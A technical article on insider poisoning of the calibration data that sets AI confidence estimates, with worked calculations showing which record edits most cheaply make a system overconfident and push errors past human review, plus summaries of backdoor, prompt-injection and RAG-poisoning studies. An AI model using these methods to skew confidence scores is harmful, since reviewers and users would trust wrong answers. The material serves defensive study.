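# Insider poisoning of calibration data and its effect on deployed confidence estimates

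## Confidence estimates and the data that calibrate them

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence estimate, a number for how likely the answer is to be right, and people or other software act on it. Before deployment, developers usually adjust these estimates using a small set of labelled examples called a calibration set. Calibration poisoning means deliberately altering this set to make the system overconfident or underconfident, which can be done without changing its answers. Insiders are best placed to do this because they are employees, contractors or software agents whose ordinary access already includes the data.

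The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses confidence estimates to decide whether to accept a model's codes for workplace injuries or a person's. Its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects short written accounts of these injuries, which *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) estimates at about 300,000 a year. Each account, such as one of a sanitation worker who slips on a wet gym floor and breaks an arm, needs six codes for things like the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. Until 2014, staff assigned all the codes. Since then, according to the Bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a machine-learning model has proposed codes, and the Bureau accepts a proposal only if the model's confidence exceeds a preset threshold. Otherwise a human coder's choice stands. The model assigned about 92% of all codes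 for survey years 2021 and 2022, and 81% for 2023.

### From raw scores to a stated confidence

A typical classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for answer $k$. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The system gives the first answer, and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.84. Language models allow the same calculation when the possible answers are a few fixed tokens, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence in words or on a scale, which is a cruder signal.

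Softmax guarantees that the numbers add up to one. It does not guarantee that answers given at 0.84 are right 84% of the time. That further property is calibration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define for a predicted answer $\hat{Y}$, a true answer $Y$ and a confidence $\hat{P}$ as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

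Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A system that gets only 65 right is overconfident, and one that gets 90 right is underconfident.

No finite sample can verify the definition directly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two cases share exactly the same value. Analysts therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal line, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin:

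$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. An invented example with 1,000 predictions and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
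| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.066. Because the formula takes absolute values, this figure does not show that the two upper bins are overconfident and the lowest is slightly underconfident. The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) calls this weakness well documented. Merging all three bins into one gives an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.742, which lowers the ECE to 0.058. The ECE drops although the predictions are the same, because the underconfident cases now offset some of the overconfident ones.

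Good calibration alone does not make a confidence estimate useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that assigns 0.6 to every email in a mailbox where 60% of the mail is spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not separate spam from legitimate mail. A deployment that sends doubtful cases to a reviewer needs confidence estimates that are both calibrated and lower on the cases the system gets wrong.

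### Why trained models need recalibration

Ordinary training can make a network overconfident. Training usually minimises negative log-likelihood, a loss that falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label. A large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by raising its confidence in those correct answers, and Guo and colleagues argue that this happens. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, and its test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which its probabilities got worse. A network of the same depth had an ECE of 16.5% on that dataset. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number, reduced it to 1.3%.

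Their wider observation that bigger and more accurate networks tend to be worse calibrated turned out not to be a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated, and concluded that architecture matters a great deal. Developers have to measure whether a given model needs correcting, and by how much.

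Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six general-purpose language models act as content moderators, deciding whether to flag each of about 1,400 items as unsafe. All six were overconfident and needed large corrections. Hu fitted one temperature $T$ per model on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits. A temperature of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and larger values pull it towards 50%. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

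If the logit for "flag" exceeds the logit for "do not flag" by 9, the uncorrected confidence is 0.9999. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.7 lowers it to about 0.97, and dividing by 9 lowers it to 0.73. The decisions stay the same, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is larger. In Hu's tests the correction cut ECE by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0, although Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 afterwards, down from 0.368. These are open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the same temperatures should not be assumed to apply to frontier systems. Still, a single number fitted to roughly 700 labelled items determined whether a moderator's confidence was near certainty or closer to three in four.

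### The life of a calibration set

A calibration set is a body of labelled examples that developers hold out from training and use either to fit a confidence adjustment or to set a threshold. (In model compression, "calibration data" means something else: sample inputs that engineers run through a network to decide how to round or prune its weights.)

The set begins as a sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, drew 1,000 injury cases at random from survey year 2011 to evaluate its coding model. A sample of that size represents common cases well but includes few rare ones. An injury type that accounts for one case in 200 will contribute about five records.

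To establish the right answers, the Bureau hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who were told to code it from scratch without conferring. Measure reports that pairs of experts agreed only 70.4% of the time, and reviewers in the national office settled the disagreements. Some of the disagreement reflects real ambiguity. A worker listed as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and the reviewers dropped two cases from the occupation test because no reliable code existed. The resulting "gold standard" consists of careful judgements, and other careful people would have judged some cases differently.

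The calibration examples must stay out of training, because a network that has learned their labels will look more accurate on them than it will be in use. The Bureau divided its remaining 1.3 million coded cases into 1.2 million for training and 100,000 for validation, so the gold standard made up less than a thousandth of the whole. Researchers set aside a larger share. Guo and colleagues, for example, reserved 5,000 of CIFAR-100's 60,000 images and 25,000 from the much larger ImageNet collection. They also note that developers can calibrate on the same validation set they use to tune other settings. Reusing the set saves labels, and it probably also means that more people and scripts handle the file.

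Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. They added it to the network as one multiplication by $1/T$ between the logits and the softmax. After that, the running system needs only the stored number, so archiving or deleting the labelled examples does not change its confidence estimates.

In deployment, those few stored values affect many decisions. Tax and colleagues describe a recalibration method, more elaborate than temperature scaling, that Meta applies to hundreds of production models. Together, these models generate over a million predictions a second.

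The sample then goes out of date as new kinds of cases appear and classifications change. In 2020 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had staff code by hand every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the model had never seen such cases, and it returned them to automatic coding only after adding them to the training data. In 2023 the injury classification was revised, and the Bureau had to translate its old labelled data into the new codes, with what it calls known imperfections. The Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows that the model's share of nature-of-injury codes fell from 95% to 72% in a year as a result, while its share of occupation codes, which belong to a separate system, rose from 83% to 89%. Updates like this require sampling new cases and revising old labels. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*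 recommends holding back a sample of cases and reassessing the system continually, so relabelling is routine at the Bureau.

### Two uses of the set

One use of calibration data is to fit a map from scores to probabilities. The developer compares the model's scores on the calibration cases with the true labels and chooses the adjustment that makes the two agree best. Temperature scaling fits one number. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no questions, fits two, a slope and an offset. All 27 live models in one of Meta's comparisons already used Platt scaling. Histogram binning is more flexible, replacing each score with the observed frequency of positive cases in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, with steps determined by the data. The system then applies the fitted map to every case it scores. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao,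 Lu and colleagues (2026) report results on held-out data. Temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's ECE on ImageNet pictures from 0.262 to 0.030, and Platt scaling reduced a language model's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.183 to 0.090.

The other use is to choose a threshold, which determines what happens at each confidence level without changing the scores. Measure's procedure at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries every threshold from 0 to 100%. For each one, it uses the model's code when confidence is above the threshold and the human code when it is below, then scores the combined codes against the gold standard. It keeps the threshold that gives the best overall quality. Muric and Minton (2026) analyse a version with two thresholds, in which the system accepts cases above the upper one, rejects cases below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers.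 The thresholds are chosen to balance accuracy against the cost of review. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, also uses calibration scores to set its cut-off.

A deployment can combine the two uses, and whether the temperature matters then depends on the review rule. If a moderator of the kind Hu tested sends its least confident half of items to people, the temperature makes no difference, because it doesn't change the order of the items. If the rule is instead to review everything with confidence below 0.9, the temperature affects how many items people review.

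### Exchangeability

Both uses assume that what held on the calibration set will hold in deployment. The usual form of this assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the combined calibration and deployment cases would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though each card dealt affects what remains, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling.

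Exchangeability makes it possible to calculate how likely a new case's score is to rank among the highest, without knowing anything about the model or how the scores are distributed. If 99 calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable and no two have the same score, the new case is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last. Its score therefore has exactly a 10% chance of being among the ten highest. This reasoning fails if something sets the new case apart from the others, because some ranks are then more likely than others, and the calibration data can't show which.

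Fitted maps depend on a similar premise. Guo and colleagues assume that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution, and Hao and colleagues expect calibrated confidence to stay reliable on new data of the same kind. Without some such link between the calibration data and new cases, accuracy observed on the calibration data is not evidence of accuracy on the new cases.

The premise often fails by accident. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the Meta models on which recalibration had performed worst and traced most of the problems to practitioners' mistakes in specifying the data, including training and test sets that plainly came from different populations. They also warn that their method's safeguards may not be enough if the relation between cases and outcomes drifts after fitting.

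The exchangeability assumption applies to labels as well as cases. A calibration set with a representative sample of injuries still breaks the assumption if its codes follow a different rule from the one that determines the right answer in deployment. Removing the cases the model got wrong also breaks it. Each remaining record is genuine and correctly labelled, but the model is more accurate on the set than it will be in deployment.

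## What calibration poisoning is and how it differs from similar attacks

An insider can create this kind of mismatch deliberately by poisoning the calibration set. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and usually its answers too. Several better-studied attacks also corrupt confidence estimates, and honest mistakes can do the same damage, so most of the published evidence is about these related problems rather than calibration poisoning itself.

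### The parts of an attack

An attacker can tamper with a calibration set in four ways. The simplest is to change a label, such as by coding a broken arm as a sprain. The attacker can also edit a case's features, for instance by deleting the words that made an injury account hard to classify. Adding or deleting records changes the mix of cases. Reassigning records between splits also changes the mix, but less noticeably, for example by moving hard cases from the calibration set into the training set and easy ones the other way. Someone who checks the records one by one could find the wrong label and perhaps the edited text, but deletion and reassignment leave no such errors in the records.

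An attacker may want the model to be overconfident, so that cases a reviewer should see go through automatically, or underconfident, so that reviewers are overloaded with cases the model got right. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes both attacks in a setting where several organisations calibrate a shared system by submitting scores that measure how badly the model fits each true answer. Dishonest participants who report scores near zero lower the shared threshold, and the resulting prediction sets miss the true answer too often. Those who report the maximum score raise the threshold and make the sets too wide to be useful. This is close to calibration poisoning but somewhat easier, because a participant can send any score without having to produce a record that would generate it.

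An insider may have a narrower goal, either to cause errors in one subgroup or to cause them on a few chosen cases. Whether this is feasible depends on the calibration method. Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every case, so an insider cannot use it to misstate confidence for one type of injury without affecting the others. The insider can do this if the developer fits a separate threshold for each type. If a set of 1,000 records includes only five of a rare type, three wrong labels would make up most of the data used to fit that type's threshold.

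The poisoning budget is the number or fraction of records the attacker can alter. Fractions can mislead when the datasets differ in size. Two percent of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1.2 million training cases is 24,000 records, while 2% of its 1,000-case gold standard is 20, which one person could edit in an afternoon.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can see the model's internals and black-box if not. In calibration poisoning, the useful thing to know is which calibration cases the model gets wrong, and an attacker only has to see the model's answers next to the labels to find out.

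### A formal threat model

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, express the budget as a distance between datasets, with separate limits for training and calibration data. For a clean labelled dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the attacker can produce any dataset in

$$B_{r_t, r_c}(\mathcal{D}) = \left\{ \tilde{\mathcal{D}} \;\middle|\; \delta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}) \le r_t,\;\; \delta(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{calib}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{calib}}) \le r_c \right\}$$

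where $r_t$ and $r_c$ are the two radii. The distance $\delta$ counts insertions, deletions and label flips:

$$\delta(A, B) = |A \setminus B| + |B \setminus A| - f(A, B)$$

The first two terms count the records that appear in only one of the datasets $A$ and $B$. They count a flipped label twice, once as the old record and once as the new one, so the formula subtracts $f$, the number of records whose label changed. Editing a record's features adds two to the total, as a deletion plus an insertion, whatever the size of the edit.

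Suppose an insider flips three labels, deletes four records, adds two and rewrites the text of one. The original and altered datasets differ in 6 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 14 records, and subtracting one for each flip gives a distance of 11. Calibration poisoning is pure when $r_t$ is zero and $r_c$ is at least one. Moving a record from the calibration set to the training set uses one unit of each radius.

The model allows for deletion, which matters for insiders. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, an earlier paper by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, covers changes to the features and labels of calibration data but, according to Scholten and Günnemann, not inserted or deleted records. Scholten and Günnemann's own distance has a smaller gap because it compares sets. Read literally, it ignores an exact copy of an existing record, although a fitting procedure would count that record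 twice.

Scholten and Günnemann also define damage strictly: an attack succeeds if it adds even one class to a given case's prediction set or removes one from it. Removing classes makes the system look more certain than it should, and adding them makes it look less certain. Coverage is ordinarily averaged over all cases, so an attack could drop the true diagnosis from one patient's set while coverage stays at 90%. They count that as a failure and build a defence that limits it. This definition applies only to prediction sets, but the distance works equally well for a temperature or any other fitted map.

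The formula doesn't refer to knowledge or intent, so a guarantee that holds throughout the ball holds against both an attacker who knows everything and a clerk who makes the same edits by accident. This is convenient for a defender, but the formula isn't enough to decide what to call an incident.

### Neighbouring ways to corrupt confidence

The problems below look alike on a reliability diagram, but they call for different repairs.

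| Problem | What changes | Do the model's answers change? | Would recalibrating on clean, representative records fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration poisoning | Calibration records | Usually not | Yes |
| Training-data poisoning | Training records, and through them the model | Not necessarily | No |
| Test-time perturbation | Each attacked input | No, by design | No |
| Poisoned content | Documents or pages the model reads | Yes | No |
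| Honest label noise | Calibration labels | Usually not | Yes |
| Distribution shift | The cases that arrive | Often | Partly, with records from the new population |

#### Poisoned training data

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of poisoning aimed at conformal prediction. The attacker alters a small share of the training images, but not the calibration images, to shrink or enlarge the prediction sets of chosen target images without changing their predicted labels.

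Finding effective poison in principle takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to know what model will result from training on it. Li and colleagues avoided retraining at every step by using a formula to estimate how a few changed examples would shift the trained weights. In the black-box version, the attacker never sees the real model or its training data and works on a stand-in trained on similar images. Li and colleagues limited each change to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, then trained eight new models on the poisoned data to test whether the attack also worked on them.

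On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, poisoning 2% of the training data shrank the targets' prediction sets by 48% under a standard conformal method, from an average of 2.0 classes to just over one. A set with one class indicates the most certainty possible for a non-empty set. Under RAPS, a variant that penalises large sets, the sets shrank by 54%, from about 2.84 classes to 1.3. Random noise in place of crafted poison shrank them by less than 32%. Three existing defences against poisoning weakened the attack but did not stop it.

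Overall coverage hardly changed because the conformal guarantee holds for any scoring model, good or bad, as long as calibration cases and new cases are scored in the same way. Even with a poisoned model, a clean calibration set still yields a threshold with the right average coverage, although the targets are harmed. Calibration poisoning differs mainly in that it attacks the guarantee itself, because the threshold then comes from cases that no longer resemble those in deployment.

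Other researchers have attacked confidence through training. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) plants a backdoor in a language model, so that a hidden trigger distorts its confidence while the model otherwise behaves normally. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable attack by malicious participants in shared training.

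#### Altered inputs

The attacks with the largest measured effects on calibration work after deployment, one input at a time. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, added small perturbations to test images and kept only those that moved the confidence without changing the predicted label. They tried four goals. The harshest, maximum miscalibration, pushes confidence up where the model is wrong and down where it is right. For an image classifier (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-100, with accuracy at 88.1% throughout, the results were:

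| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |

These figures are for the black-box version, in which the attacker only queries the model. The underconfidence attack took about 74 queries per image on average. For images that started near 90% confidence, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries and raising it by ten took 36.5.

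The overconfidence figure looks mild because of how ECE is calculated. If a model states 100% confidence in every prediction, its ECE equals its error rate, here about 0.12. ECE approaches the same value when an insider drives a fitted temperature towards zero. A temperature large enough to flatten all 100 probabilities to 1% would instead give an ECE of 0.87. Overconfidence in an accurate model will therefore always look like a smaller problem than underconfidence when measured by ECE alone, even though a system that is 100% confident in everything would send no errors to a reviewer.

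An attacker who can only poison a calibration set, however, cannot achieve maximum miscalibration. A fitted calibration map gives two cases with the same logits the same confidence, whether or not the model is right about them. To treat them differently, the attacker has to alter the cases themselves. This takes more effort, because Obadinma and colleagues' attacker must perturb every input whose confidence is to change, whereas a poisoned temperature applies to all future cases after a single fit.

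*The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graph neural networks, which classify items such as bank accounts partly by their links to other items. Its attack, UGCA, adds or removes links of one target account. The attack is white-box and leaves the calibration data clean. At each step, it estimates which change would bring the model's probabilities closest to uniform, penalizes changes likely to flip the predicted label, and keeps several candidate graphs. In one comparison, UGCA succeeded on all 100 targets and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average, while a simpler gradient attack succeeded on 76 and lowered it by 0.29. On the PubMed dataset with temperature scaling, ECE was 0.135 under UGCA and 0.074 under a direct adaptation of the earlier image attack.

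The calibration method mattered a good deal. With DCGC, which adjusts the weights of the graph's links, the same two figures on PubMed were 0.065 and 0.062. Dang and colleagues also derive that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. This follows directly for underconfidence attacks, since the worst-case ECE is accuracy minus one over the number of classes. It does not hold for overconfidence attacks under the usual ECE, because the worst-case ECE equals the error rate, which falls as accuracy rises. Obadinma and colleagues likewise expect overconfidence attacks to do more harm to less accurate models.

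#### Poisoned content

Two papers from November 2026 measured how reading false material affects a model's confidence. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four "decision models", which return a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 synthetic browser tasks showed records on a page and asked the model to click the right button. The attacker controlled one comment on the page, which contained either a false result or a false reading of the records.

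Mean ECE rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with false results and 36.1% with false readings. For one model, Jev 1.13, false results cut accuracy from 95% to 37%, while average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. In six of eight combinations of model and attack, most of the answers that were right on clean pages but wrong under attack had confidence of 0.8 or more, so a review threshold of 0.8 would have missed them.

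*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that answers questions about UK building regulations from a document store. The study planted five false passages for each of 75 of the benchmark's 150 questions, then asked all 150 and had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5. ECE rose from 0.104 to 0.309. Answers with the top rating were right 91.4% of the time on the clean store and 61.6% on the poisoned one. Correct answers no longer got higher ratings than wrong ones, so adjusting the scale could not have made the ratings separate the two. The study tested only one system with one model.

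In both studies, the confidence became wrong because the answers became wrong. A developer who tracks accuracy would see it fall, so this kind of attack is easier to notice than calibration poisoning. The remedy also differs. On a subset of 48 tasks in the browser study, letting a related model reason for about 30 tokens raised accuracy on poisoned pages from 39% to 96%, but better reasoning does not correct a temperature fitted to false labels.

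A related experiment shows that the damage depends on the difference between calibration and deployment conditions. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), an attacker shows a model a fabricated transcript in which other AI agents all assert the wrong answer. A threshold fitted beforehand on clean cases then no longer achieves the intended coverage. When the researchers fitted the threshold on cases with the same peer pressure, average coverage returned to 90.0% and the rate of acting on a wrong answer fell from 12.1% to 2.6%. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) likewise studies calibrating on deliberately attacked examples to control coverage on attacked inputs. Deliberately altering a calibration set can therefore be a defence, and it counts as poisoning only if the purpose is to make the deployed estimates wrong.

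#### Honest noise and honest shift

Calibration sets contain errors even when no one has tampered with them. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) used a real dataset that earlier researchers had used for conformal calibration, and 4.6% of its labels were wrong. Cleaning reduced that to under 0.9% and made the prediction sets smaller at every calibration size tested, from 500 to 9,500 records.

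Random label errors usually make the model look less accurate than it is, so the system becomes too cautious. Penso (2026), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that standard conformal prediction on noisy labels tends to give overly large sets. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that, for numerical predictions, random noise in only the calibration labels likewise widened the intervals and raised coverage above its target. This caution is not guaranteed, however. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that a threshold fitted to noisy labels guarantees coverage of the noisy labels but not of the true ones.

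An attacker can choose whether wrong labels raise or lower the model's apparent accuracy. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 calibration cases right. If 46 labels go wrong at random, about 41 of them will belong to cases the model got right, and its apparent accuracy will drop to roughly 86%. If an insider instead relabels 46 of the model's 100 mistakes to match its answers, the same number of wrong labels raises its apparent accuracy to 94.6%.

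Honest errors can also be in that dangerous direction if they follow the model's answers. A labeller who sees the model's suggestion first may accept it. The Bureau's experts coded their cases from scratch, which guards against this.

Distribution shift is a more common innocent cause of overconfidence. Penso explains how this happens when a network is moved to a new kind of data. The network's accuracy is usually still higher on the old, labelled data, so calibrating there overestimates accuracy and leaves part of the overconfidence uncorrected. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) fitted conformal thresholds on clean photographs and applied them to artificially brightened ones. Although nobody had tampered with the calibration records, the prediction sets contained the true class only 84.1% of the time at medium severity and 74.6% at the highest. An investigator who finds a system overconfident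 in production should therefore suspect shift well before sabotage, unless the records themselves show evidence of tampering.

### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer drops 100 "ambiguous" examples in good faith from a set of 1,000. If the model is right on 850 of the 900 clear cases and 50 of the 100 ambiguous ones, the deletion raises its measured accuracy from 90% to 94.4%. In Scholten and Günnemann's terms, this is a change of distance 100. A saboteur who deleted the same records would do the same harm, but the engineer's deletion is a sampling error rather than poisoning because the engineer didn't intend the harm.

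Leaving ambiguous cases out of the calibration set is sometimes justified. The Bureau's reviewers had little choice but to drop the two cases that had no reliable occupation code. Leaving such cases out is correct if the deployed system also sends them to people by the same rule. It becomes a problem when the rule applies only to the calibration set. A malicious insider would offer the same explanation as an honest engineer, so it helps to know whether someone wrote the rule down before seeing which cases the model got wrong. An engineer who learns of the effect and keeps the deletions to preserve it is poisoning the data.

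Editing the fitted temperature directly is parameter tampering, not calibration poisoning, because the calibration set is unchanged and $r_c$ is zero. It can have a larger effect than poisoning, since the editor can enter any number while a poisoner is limited to values that the altered records will produce. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct training data, raising only the temperature, from 4 to 35, lowered a classifier's average confidence on unfamiliar images from 0.90 to 0.37, while test accuracy stayed around 94%.

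The difference between editing the temperature and poisoning the data matters most in an investigation. Anyone with intact calibration records can refit the temperature and see that it differs from the stored value, but refitting on poisoned records reproduces the bad temperature and so appears to confirm it.

The most awkward case is an insider who leaks the calibration set to the people training the model. The set remains complete, unaltered and correctly labelled. But if the leaked cases go into training, the model learns their labels, and a temperature fitted to those cases will be too low.

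*FLAME* (2026) compares methods of fine-tuning language models for several clients with separate data. It reports a rough measurement of calibration error (ECE) with temperatures fitted on the training labels and on held-out examples. For FedLEASE, ECE was 0.203 with the training labels and 0.087 with held-out examples, and for FedDPA it was 0.210 and 0.104. The choice made almost no difference for FedAvg and FLoRG. The two fits used somewhat different test data, so small gaps mean little, but the large ones suggest that the harm from fitting on training labels depends on how thoroughly the model has memorised its training data.

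The formal model counts a leak of calibration records into the training data only as a change to the training data, so $r_t$ equals the number of leaked records and $r_c$ is zero. The same was true of the 2024 attack on training images, but that attack preserved average coverage, and a leak can destroy it. Scholten and Günnemann's proof that their scores stay exchangeable requires every case to be scored without regard to which dataset it belongs to, and a model trained on the calibration cases no longer does that. Two separate radii cannot represent the fact that the same record is now in both sets. Because a calibration set is defined partly by being held out, a leak intended to distort confidence should be classed as calibration poisoning that changes how records are assigned to splits. It is also the only version of the attack that comparing the calibration file with its original would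 never reveal.

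## How tampering changes fitted probabilities

An insider who alters the calibration records changes the deployed confidence only through the rule that fits a map to those records. Ten bad records can lower a confidence estimate by ten points under one rule and by less than one point under another. The figures below for poisoned sets are calculated from the fitting rules, not measured. Two searches of arXiv found no experiment that deliberately poisons the calibration set of temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning or isotonic regression. The closest measurements concern random label errors.

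### Temperature scaling

With two possible answers, all that matters about a record's scores is the margin $m$, the logit of the predicted answer minus the logit of the other. Temperature scaling reports a confidence of $\sigma(m/T)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the two-answer form of softmax. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the label of record $i$ agrees with the model's answer and 0 if it does not, and write $\alpha$ for $1/T$. The developer chooses $\alpha$ to minimise the log-loss

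$$L(\alpha) = -\sum_i \bigl[c_i \log \sigma(\alpha m_i) + (1-c_i)\log(1-\sigma(\alpha m_i))\bigr].$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives the first-order condition

$$\sum_i m_i\,\bigl(c_i - \sigma(\alpha m_i)\bigr) = 0.$$

Each record contributes to the fit of $\alpha$ its margin times the difference between the outcome and the model's stated probability. This contribution is positive for correct records, which favours a larger $\alpha$ and higher confidence, and negative for wrong ones. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 calibration experiments, that the loss is convex in $\alpha$, so a bisection search on its slope finds the optimum. An insider who has the scores and labels can run the same search to learn in advance what temperature a given edit will produce.

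For example, a calibration set might have 1,000 two-answer examples, all with a margin of 4, of which the model gets 900 right. The condition reduces to $4\,(900 - 1000\,\sigma(4\alpha)) = 0$, so the fitted confidence is 90%, equal to the accuracy. This means $4/T = \ln 9$, so $T$ is about 1.82. The table shows how several kinds of tampering change this fit.

| Change to the calibration set | Fitted $T$ | Reported confidence at margin 4 |
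|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 90% |
| Relabel 80 errors as correct | 1.03 | 98% |
| Delete 82 errors | 1.02 | 98% |
| Add 1,120 correct records with margin 1.3 | 1.03 | 98% |
| Add 10 mislabelled records with margin 40 | 2.89 | 80% |

The model is still right 90% of the time in every row. When it reports 98% confidence, a user expects one error in 50 but gets one in 10. Without any calibration the model would have reported $\sigma(4)$, or 98.2%, so the overconfidence attack does little more than cancel the correction. A developer would also see a fitted temperature near 1 if the model had needed no correction.

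If an insider relabelled all 100 errors, the log-loss would have no minimum. It would keep falling as $T$ approached zero, until the optimiser reached whatever limit the developer had set. An insider can also rewrite an error's features until the model is nearly undecided about it. The error's margin is then close to zero, so it has little effect on the fitted $T$. This is almost equivalent to deleting the error, but it leaves the number of records unchanged.

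#### Why confident errors weigh more

Lowering confidence by ten points took 10 added records, while raising it by eight took over a thousand. The reason is in the contributions. At the current fit, an added record with margin $m$ contributes

$$-m\,\sigma(\alpha m) \;\text{ if wrong,} \qquad \frac{m}{1+e^{\alpha m}} \;\text{ if correct.}$$

For a wrong record, $\sigma(\alpha m)$ approaches 1 as the margin grows, so the contribution approaches $-m$ and grows in size without bound. For a correct record, the contribution peaks at about $0.278\,T$, when $m$ is about $1.28\,T$, and then falls towards zero because the exponential in the denominator outgrows the margin. A correct, high-confidence answer therefore hardly affects the fit.

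Dividing a contribution by the curvature of the loss, $\sum_i m_i^2\,\sigma(\alpha m_i)(1-\sigma(\alpha m_i))$, gives the approximate change in $\alpha$. The curvature here is 1,440, and the reported confidence at margin 4 changes by 0.36 per unit of $\alpha$, so one record moves that confidence by its contribution divided by 4,000:

| One change to the toy set | Change in reported confidence (percentage points) |
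|---|---|
| Add a wrong record, margin 40 | −1.00 |
| Add a wrong record, margin 4 | −0.09 |
| Add a correct record, margin 40 | less than 0.000001 |
| Add a correct record, margin 4 | +0.01 |
| Add a correct record, margin 2.3 (the most effective) | +0.013 |
| Delete an error, margin 4 | +0.09 |
| Relabel an error as correct, margin 4 | +0.10 |

The figure of 1,120 follows from the same bound. At the value of $\alpha$ that gives 98%, the original records sum to $4\,(900-980) = -320$, so the added records must contribute $+320$. The temperature is then about 1.03, which limits each added record to at most 0.286, and the insider needs at least 1,119 records. To get by with that few, the insider would have to add correctly labelled cases on which the model is only mildly confident, about 79% before calibration. With correct records of margin 4, the number rises to 4,000.

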